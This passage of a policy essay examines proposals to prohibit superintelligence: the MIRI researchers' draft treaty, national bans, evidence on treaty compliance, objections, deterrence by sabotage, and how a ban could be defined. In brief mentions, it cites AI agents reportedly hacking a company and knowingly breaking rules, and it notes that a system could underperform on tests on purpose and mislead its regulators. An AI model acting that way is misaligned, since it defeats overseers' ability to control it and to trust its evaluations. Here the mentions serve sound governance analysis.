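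The argument for enforcement depends on persuasion almost as much as the argument for condemnation does. A coalition of great powers that feared dangerous AI could probably coerce a small country that did not. But nobody could coerce the United States and China into forming the coalition, so both governments would have to be persuaded first.

### What the draft agreement would do

Yudkowsky's colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) draft a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. They would also give up work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows which step would be the fatal one. The draft bans training runs above a set amount of computation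 and requires permission for medium-sized ones. It restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, because such progress would let people build dangerous systems with less hardware. Companies could still run existing chatbots and develop narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis.

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in its territory and bring it into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would watch how they used them, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

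A Coalition Technical Body would run this system under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's actions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, at the site. Scher and colleagues chose this design because the two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them.

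*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, more closely resembles the United Nations. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members. A majority could order an inspection, and no single country could block one. That would make cheating easier to catch but give the great powers more reason not to join.

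In the version with a two-member council, countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. They could still rent computing power, under supervision, from data centres in member countries. This is outcasting as Hathaway and Shapiro describe it, and also the main inducement to join, since members may own and use chips if they accept monitoring. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

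The paper also estimates how much time a partial ban would gain. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates support Yudkowsky's demand for a universal rule, but they weaken his claim that anything less is useless. Two years could be valuable if governments used them to negotiate, or if researchers learned something about controlling AI.

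A member that suspected another of a breach would first ask it for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the Council then found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, a government must try other measures before taking such action. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change. Other members promise not to retaliate. The same measures apply to non-members, including countries that have left.

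Most of these provisions have an ancestor in earlier arms control, though the draft often changes what it borrows.

| Provision in the draft | Earlier model | What the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb | Members must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop non-members |
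| Register of chips and their locations | START I (1991), under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons | Private companies own most of the assets |
| Monitoring of chip factories | INF Treaty (1987), which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile sites | Monitoring covers a civilian industry that is still producing |
| Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | The Council must approve each inspection unanimously |
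| Deadline for answering an accusation | Chemical Weapons Convention, ten days | Five days |
| Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention, 90 days' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

Scher and colleagues cite these precedents to show that governments have accepted similar mechanisms before. They do not claim that the precedents show such mechanisms would work for AI.

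The change to challenge inspections is a serious weakness. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. Each could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, since the Council acts by consensus. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own intelligence operations and allows any member to take Protective Actions without prior approval. The two countries that matter most could therefore enforce the agreement against each other only with the powers they already have. That might still deter cheating, and both would know far more about each other's data centres than they do now, but it falls far short of the common power Hobbes had in mind.

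Some of this force would probably also be unlawful, which was the point of Yudkowsky's distinction. Members can agree among themselves not to object to a strike, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never joined. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and says that it may justify acting before a superintelligence exists. The Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many international lawyers would allow force beforehand only if an attack were imminent, if at all. A training run in a country that intended no harm would be hard to classify as an armed attack or an imminent one. Without authorisation from the Security Council, a strike might well break the prohibition on war that governments have spent a century building.

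The authors admit other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft therefore proposes reaching it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Later they would warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps.

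### Starting with bans at home

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with national laws. His earlier proposal was closer to MIRI's. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, wanted states to ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power and to negotiate an international agency to enforce the ban. By 2026 he had largely given up on the agency. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, asked the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an agreement whose members would each do the same. Members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build it. In a September article for the British broadcaster LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he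 rejected a global regulator and called instead for "a coalition of strong countries" to ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else built it.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, recommended the same order for Britain in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' systems only with their consent, so it could not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

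Politicians have taken up the idea. Alex Sobel, a member of the British parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international agreement. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support such a law. It argues that the important change is AI safety becoming a matter for defence ministries, which are readier than technology ministries to impose costly restrictions. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari also wants a ban on superintelligence and says that action can't wait until 2027.

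If countries started with national bans, existing police, courts and prisons would enforce each ban from the first day, and nobody would have to create an international body. The disadvantage, which Hobbes identified, is that the first country to pass a ban gives something up before it knows whether its rivals will.

Miotti answers that no country has an interest in building a machine that could overpower its own government. If that is true, the first country to ban such machines gives up much less than it seems to. It still gives up something, because a cautious law would also rule out some useful and safe systems that a rival could go on building.

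The coalition's leverage abroad comes from the supply chain. Miotti notes that nearly all the most advanced AI chips depend on Nvidia's designs, factories in Taiwan and machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A coalition that controlled these could delay most countries for a long time. China would be harder to delay because it has its own chip industry. Miotti hopes for bilateral agreements backed by "credible deterrence". If China declined, the coalition would have to rely on deterrence alone, and its members would be trying to stop a nuclear power from doing something they had only just banned themselves.

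### Do treaties need a sword?

The draft and Miotti both assume that a treaty without enforcement would fail. Political scientists and lawyers have argued about this for decades, mostly using evidence from treaties unrelated to AI. States appear to keep most of their treaties most of the time, though few treaties are backed by strong enforcement.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), thought this was roughly what one should expect. Governments negotiate treaties that suit them, and their officials then follow the rules routinely. When a state does break a treaty, they argued, it is often because the text is ambiguous, the government can't do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. States seldom set out to cheat. Chayes and Chayes therefore thought that clearer rules, open reporting and practical help do more for compliance than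 sanctions, which are expensive and do little for such problems.

Russia's record under the Montreal Protocol fits this account. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia missed its deadline for ending production of ozone-damaging chemicals. Other countries pressured it but also helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped a few years later. A similar mix of pressure and aid would suit a government that signed an AI treaty and lacked the staff to find all its chips, but not one that was hiding them.

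George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may show only that treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two rivals each plan to build 100 missiles. If they sign a treaty that limits each to 110, both will comply without inspectors or penalties, and the treaty will have changed nothing. If the limit is 10, both are much safer, but a state that secretly built 50 would have a decisive advantage. A deeper treaty therefore gives states more reason to cheat, and a larger penalty is needed to deter them.

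A government that simply weighs costs and benefits will keep a treaty only if *g* < *p* × *L*, where *g* is what it would gain by cheating, *p* is the chance that others catch it, and *L* is what it would then lose. If it has an even chance of being caught, the loss must be more than twice the gain. A government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would need no penalty, because its *g* would be negative, but *g* would be enormous for one that expected superintelligence to let it dominate the world. A ban on superintelligence would be a very deep treaty for the second kind of government, so the good record of shallow treaties is weak evidence of how it would behave.

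Another difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. If the states that sign already intended to comply, their compliance doesn't show that the treaty had an effect. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), argued that these countries had differed from the rest before they signed, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with otherwise similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The treaty may therefore have changed some countries' behaviour, but a simple comparison of members and non-members would have exaggerated its effect.

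The broadest evidence comes from *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. In the latter fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to have the potential to make a treaty more effective.

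This is the best statistical support for the enforcement camp, but it is not very strong. States may accept penalties most readily where they already intend to comply, so the selection problem could affect this finding too. Penalties in past treaties also have little in common with an air strike on a data centre. Finally, Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties which worked seemed to do so through socialisation and norms more than through slow legal processes, which is closer to Finnemore and Sikkink's view than to Hobbes's.

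Even the success of trade treaties would be hard to repeat with AI. If one country imposes an illegal tariff, another can respond with its own, and both know this in advance. Responding in kind to a forbidden AI project would mean starting another, which the treaty exists to prevent. Members would have to use some other penalty, which would probably hurt the countries imposing it too.

Human rights treaties are a harder test for the view that only force works, because one government gains little by punishing another for mistreating its own citizens. Oona Hathaway, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), found that countries that ratified human rights treaties often behaved no better, and sometimes worse, than countries that did not. She suggested that some governments sign for the publicity, since nobody will check. Simmons, however, found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*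 (2009) that ratification could change what a government did without foreign enforcement, because it put an issue on the national agenda, gave people grounds to sue and encouraged them to organise. For example, countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy tended to torture less after ratifying the Convention against Torture.

The effect was weak in stable democracies, which had less to change, and in stable dictatorships, where citizens could not safely make demands. China is a stable dictatorship. The United States has long counted as a stable democracy, but on AI it would have much to change. American voters and courts might hold their government to a treaty on superintelligence, but Chinese citizens would have far less chance of doing so. An American government that knew this would want inspectors.

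## The case against seeking a prohibition

Inspectors help only if governments let them in and act on what they find. Some people doubt that the great powers would do either, and think governments should not seek a ban on dangerous AI at all. They often raise several objections at once: powerful states would ignore a ban, only careful developers would obey it, there is nothing to ban yet, and anyone strong enough to enforce it would threaten everybody else. These objections are worth considering separately, partly because they do not all fit together. Someone who expects every great power to ignore a ban has little reason to fear that its enforcers will rule the world.

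### Powerful states break their promises

Many people who call a prohibition futile share Yudkowsky's fear of superintelligence. They agree with him that attacking AI researchers is wrong and useless, but doubt that a treaty would do much better. They think international law restrains only governments that had little wish to break it, and they cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had given up its nuclear weapons.

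When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads. Moscow kept the launch codes, but the warheads still gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had sent the last warheads to Russia by mid-1996, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

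American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances", a weaker word than "guarantees", which people often use for them. The signatories agreed to consult one another if questions arose, and to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but none of them promised to defend Ukraine. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia declined to take part.

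The Budapest Memorandum therefore supports a narrower conclusion than critics draw. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons, which outsiders could count as they left the country, and in return Russia made a promise about its future conduct that carried no penalty if broken. Yudkowsky could cite the same case in favour of enforcement. It is still a warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty, because a country that dismantles its data centres cannot quickly rebuild them if its rival changes its mind.

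The critics also doubt that governments would carry out the threats on which an enforced treaty depends. Leaders often announce a firm position, retreat from part of it and call the result a success. Striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would take far more resolve than carrying out most of the threats they have abandoned. During the Cold War both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a government might expect to win a race to superintelligence and would act on that belief even if it was wrong. Many governments also did too little about climate change even after scientists broadly agreed about the problem, and AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about the dangers of AI.

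Technical progress may also undermine a treaty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, tracking specialised chips will work only for a while.

The best reply is that slowing a violator is useful even if nobody can stop it. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and took 21 years to test a bomb. Western governments did not fight for Ukraine, but they gave it large amounts of weapons and money even though they did not believe the war threatened their own existence. They might do more against a project that they thought could kill their own citizens. A cheat also may not be able to spread its training across thousands of ordinary servers, because machines in distant buildings exchange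 data slowly, and a project that needed even 1 per cent of the world's processors would be hard to hide.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether American and Chinese interests diverge as sharply as the critics assume. They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they find less secrecy and looser technology controls so far than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its own export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that chips will decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to do that. If Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, China may feel that it has to join one. This argument is fair, but it rests largely on what China says and does in public, which would look much the same if China had a secret programme. China could also change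 course while a treaty was in force.

### A ban that only the careful obey

Another worry is that a ban would first stop the companies most worried about superintelligence, while a security service that answers to no court or newspaper might carry on, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons after agreeing to give them up. On this argument, even a treaty that delayed superintelligence by two years could be worse than none, because careless or brutal governments would use that time to catch up.

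Some people conclude that those who are careful should race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead over China, so that it could use part of that lead for safety research and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down once it was ahead. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

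A race also favours careless developers, because they save time by skipping safety work. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at human-level general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Whether a ban that some developers evade is better than a race depends on how many careless developers it stops and how much safer the careful ones are.

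An example with invented numbers shows how a ban could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that, without a ban, there is a 40 per cent chance that a careful developer builds superintelligence first and a 40 per cent chance that a careless one does. If careful projects end in disaster one time in ten and careless ones one time in two, the total risk is 4 + 20 = 24 per cent. Now suppose a ban stops every careful developer but none of the careless ones. The total risk rises if the chance that a careless developer succeeds goes above 48 per cent, since half of 48 is 24. This would happen if careless developers gained just over a fifth of the 40 per cent chance that careful ones lost.

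If careful projects failed four times in ten, the total risk without a ban would be 36 per cent. Careless developers would then have to fill more than four-fifths of the gap before the ban did harm. The objection should therefore matter more to people who think careful companies know how to build superintelligence fairly safely than to Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody does. These calculations cover only accidents, and some critics fear a cruel government that keeps control of its superintelligence more than one that loses it.

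Treaty drafters can protect careful countries by binding nobody until certain others have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it. Any one of them can hold up the rest, and the treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. An AI treaty might need to name only a few countries, but those two would be among them. Miotti's plan to start with national bans lacks this protection.

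### Banning what does not exist

One objection, made in a reply to Miotti in the magazine *Persuasion*, is that nobody can ban what does not exist. Rendall and colleagues quote a related doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked how anyone could "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Legislators who tried might write a rule too vague to apply to anyone, or one that covered the wrong systems. Waiting would let them see what the danger looked like.

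Some AI researchers have similar reservations. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over red lines for AI systems that do AI research on their own. One participant thought that lines drawn too early could hinder beneficial development. Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that worries people. A former researcher at a leading laboratory was more favorable, comparing a red line to the dumbest possible supervisor, but also the most trustworthy one.

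Fear of a technology can also deprive people of its benefits. Michael Kratsios, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, compared AI with nuclear power in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said that nuclear power could have been the foundation of an abundant future, but that the world had left it unrealised for decades. He wanted governments to concentrate on concrete opportunities rather than "speculative risks".

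Countries can ban something that does not yet exist. In 1998, a year after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty that forbids cloning human beings. Nobody had cloned a human then, and nobody is known to have done so since. But the treaty's drafters could describe the procedure they were forbidding, whereas people usually define superintelligence by what it could do, which is harder to check before someone has built it.

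Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, hardly anyone could have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare turned out to be possible. This example shows that ignorance is a poor reason for confidence, but it does not show that superintelligence is coming.

The pace of progress is a better reason not to wait. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many people now expect AI to match human abilities within a decade. Companies also use AI to build better AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja could still clearly distinguish research that AI assists from research that AI carries out on its own. A year later, Rendall and colleagues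 thought the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering was arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. They also cite investigations into OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

Superintelligence may not be imminent, but treaties are slow. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, then waited four years for it to take effect. A government that waited for proof that superintelligence was possible would probably get its treaty after somebody had built it. It might also get little warning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that people can improve a model considerably after training.

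### The danger of a powerful enforcer

A body able to stop anyone from building superintelligence would need extensive powers to locate the world's large computer clusters, enter private premises and perhaps watch researchers. Kratsios thinks such a body would defeat its own purpose. He told the New Delhi summit that fear of risk becomes an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation, which increase the danger of AI "being used for tyrannical control".

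How worrying this is depends on what the body does. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in a single international monopoly, similar to American plans for atomic energy in 1946. Whoever controlled such a monopoly might end up controlling a superintelligence that no other government could resist. A body that only forbade such systems would have inspectors and the support of some armies, but no superintelligence of its own. Its members could also restrict its authority to large clusters of chips, with no say over what people write or do with ordinary software. Inspectors might still abuse their access, and governments might be tempted to widen the body's mandate, but other states could remain strong enough to push back.

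The danger also has to be compared with what would happen without a prohibition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies, countries or individuals, according to the United Nations transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. If he is right, people who fear tyranny have reason to worry about whoever wins an unregulated race as well as the inspectors.

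The more immediate fear in poorer countries is that a ban would freeze the present distribution of technology. At the same debate, Yejin Choi of Stanford University said that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for fair access to computing power. A treaty that restricted chips could make such access harder to achieve. The version drafted by MIRI's researchers would do little to reassure other countries, because the initial members of its council would be the United States and China.

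Countries such as India have some grounds for suspicion. Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that the previous American administration had planned export rules that put such countries in a second tier, and that President Trump had repealed them. A government that had just escaped one set of restrictions might not welcome another, even if the UN endorsed it.

The drafters reply that members would keep their access to chips and to existing AI systems. That might be a reasonable bargain for a country with no prospect of building a frontier model, provided the treaty guaranteed a supply of chips rather than leaving it to the goodwill of the two largest members. The alternative also involves dependence. Kratsios called complete technological self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country and urged his audience to adopt American technology quickly.

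### Washington's refusal

The United States government has rejected international control of AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that at the Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios said his country "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that he called existential risk an "ideological fixation". In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He thought AI policy had to be local, and that joining international efforts was either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

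The government has not refused every kind of rule or declaration. It joined 91 countries and organisations in signing the summit's Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, although it had not signed the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Kratsios also said regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, and promised to work with Congress on a national framework. In September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

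Read narrowly, the refusal applies only to international bodies and would leave room for Miotti's coalition of countries that each pass their own ban. But a government that regards existential risk as an ideological fixation has no reason to pass one. It would first have to change its mind about the danger, and a better-designed treaty would not persuade it to do so.

Commercial interest also works against a prohibition. CSIS describes a July 2025 executive order that aims to get other countries to adopt American AI technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios said America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A ban on superintelligence would remove part of what their investors hope for, though companies could still use the data centres to run existing models.

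### Deterrence by sabotage

If the great powers won't sign a treaty, they might still restrain each other by threats. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project.

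The scheme builds on things governments already do. Each superpower spies on the other's AI projects and makes clear what it would not tolerate. The main example is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. If a rival went ahead anyway, the other side would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. As a last step, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected this response would hesitate to go ahead. The plan also calls for building data centres in remote areas, where an attack need not kill civilians.

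MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because a country would strike before its rival had finished building its AI, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country could probably stop its rival in time, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

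Critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to slow progress rather than halt it permanently, and warn of military escalation. If developers made their systems very hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

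Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, pointed out another weakness. A country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers an attack, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer methods if those were less likely to provoke an attack. That seems plausible, but making a race slower and somewhat safer is less than a ban is supposed to achieve.

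The most important criticism is that MAIM needs much of what a treaty needs. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it and believes that someone would notice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the lines that trigger a response have to be clear and possible to monitor. One example it gives is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. MIRI doubts that an intelligence recursion would work as a line. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so there may be no moment when a rival could say they had crossed it. By the time the change was obvious, there might be too little time to respond.

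Monitoring another country's AI progress is just as hard. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A government might miss such a breakthrough and act too late, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack for no reason. Each side would know the other could make this mistake, which would give both a motive to strike early.

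Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country could demand inspections of a rival under threat of sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't credible until the country can see what its rival is doing, and it can't see that without the inspections. The country could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but that would be closer to blackmail and much more likely to start a war. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or building large data centres, where outsiders can see more. Its draft treaty does something similar. Drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits.

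Hendrycks and Khoja concede part of this, writing that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They deny that the lines have to be precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be. Talks could make the lines clearer over time. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

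Their defence makes deterrence look more like a route to an agreement than a substitute for one. Rivals who already watch and threaten each other may be more willing to accept inspectors, which gives MAIM an advantage over a treaty that both must sign first. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers also leaves the United States and China to police each other, and differs mainly in putting the agreement before the threats.

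MAIM also depends on a norm. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They accept that few people see it that way yet, but expect opinion to change as national security officials grasp the stakes. Until then, most of the world would see a government that bombed a foreign data centre as the aggressor.

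## Whether the forbidden act can be defined and agreed to be wrong

Governments that want to ban certain AI projects by treaty, or treat a rival's project as an act of war, would have to say which projects count, as would anyone who wants to make people ashamed of working on them. Lawmakers have had centuries to define murder. People who draft AI prohibitions have mostly defined what is forbidden by what a system causes, what it can do, how much computing power went into it, or what people use it for.

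### How the law defines murder

To prove murder in English law, a prosecutor has to show an act, a death that it caused, and an intention to kill or seriously injure. UNODC uses much the same criteria when it counts homicides. The accused can raise one of a short list of defences, such as diminished responsibility, which reduces the crime to manslaughter.

Judges have defined the limits of murder case by case. In 1884 they decided that two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy could not plead necessity. In 1998 the House of Lords heard the appeal of a man who had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in a temper, apparently without wanting to kill him. The Lords held that a jury could find intent in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the man knew it, and they replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. By then, courts had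 been convicting murderers for centuries without a settled rule on this point.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that an AI ban could not leave its boundaries to be settled later in this way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the lawyer argues, the result is tragic but society survives. The threat of prison also discourages people from coming close to breaking the law. An AI ban, by contrast, would probably begin as product-safety law, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. Multinationals already comply with the letter of tax law while achieving perhaps 80 per cent of what it was meant to prevent, and an AGI ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be useless.

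This argument is convincing about mistaken approvals, because a court that wrongly cleared a superintelligence project might never hear another case. But a court that wrongly stopped a harmless project would cost a company some money and perhaps delay a useful product, which society would easily survive. Vague wording is therefore less dangerous if developers have to prove that a system is safe than if the government has to prove that it isn't. A licensing authority can put that burden on developers much more easily than a criminal court, which presumes innocence.

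The wording still matters. For example, suppose a company wants to discover drugs, and nobody there wants to hurt anyone. It downloads an existing AI model, trains it further to do AI engineering, and has several thousand copies of it design a better model, which the company then trains. Every Friday, an engineer reads a summary of the copies' plans and approves them.

### Banning an outcome

The simplest approach is to forbid the harm itself, as the law of murder does. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed at its launch, says that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." A rule worded this way would cover every way of losing control, including ways nobody has thought of, and a developer could not avoid it by changing its hardware or methods.

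But such a rule gives an inspector nothing to measure. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' call is not binding and does not specify which capabilities would trigger intervention. Until people lose control of a system, its developer can claim to control it. The drug company would pass inspection because its engineer could, or at least believes they could, refuse approval on any Friday.

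The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to base a rule on an outcome in a way that lets members apply it before the outcome happens. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so under the draft, members will assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to build a superintelligence.

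A prosecutor in a murder trial has to prove intent, so this presumption is closer to those in some drug laws. Singapore law presumes that anyone caught with more than two grams of heroin is a trafficker unless he can show otherwise. Such a presumption makes a rule much easier to enforce, but members would sometimes treat a careless developer, or one with an innocent purpose, as though it had tried to build something that could kill everyone.

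### Banning a capability

The lawyer would forbid the precursors of a dangerous system and impose strict liability, so a developer who violated the ban would be liable whatever it intended. Domestic law similarly punishes attempted murder and conspiracy, and many countries forbid people to own machine guns or drive drunk, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The lawyer suggests, only as examples, that the ban could cover systems that can replicate on their own, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

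The same essay takes nuclear arms control as its model and cites figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Neither figure is a limit that a treaty imposes on every state, so they are weaker precedents than they seem. Nuclear inspectors use the first to plan their checks, and the second comes from a voluntary arrangement among countries that export missile technology. The figures do show that officials can agree on numbers for a danger they can measure, but nobody has an equivalent unit for deception.

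Scientists from China and the West tried to word such a ban in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The statement would rule out any system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It would also rule out systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines. This matters because a rule about capability depends on tests, and a system that performed badly on purpose would pass them. A developer could also avoid running a test it expected its system to fail.

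Whether the drug company complies with the statement depends on how a few words are read. Its copies of the model are improving AI, but a human approves the work, so the company would say it complies. A regulator could reply that the statement covers what a system is *able* to do without approval, and that an engineer who reads one summary a week isn't giving much assistance.

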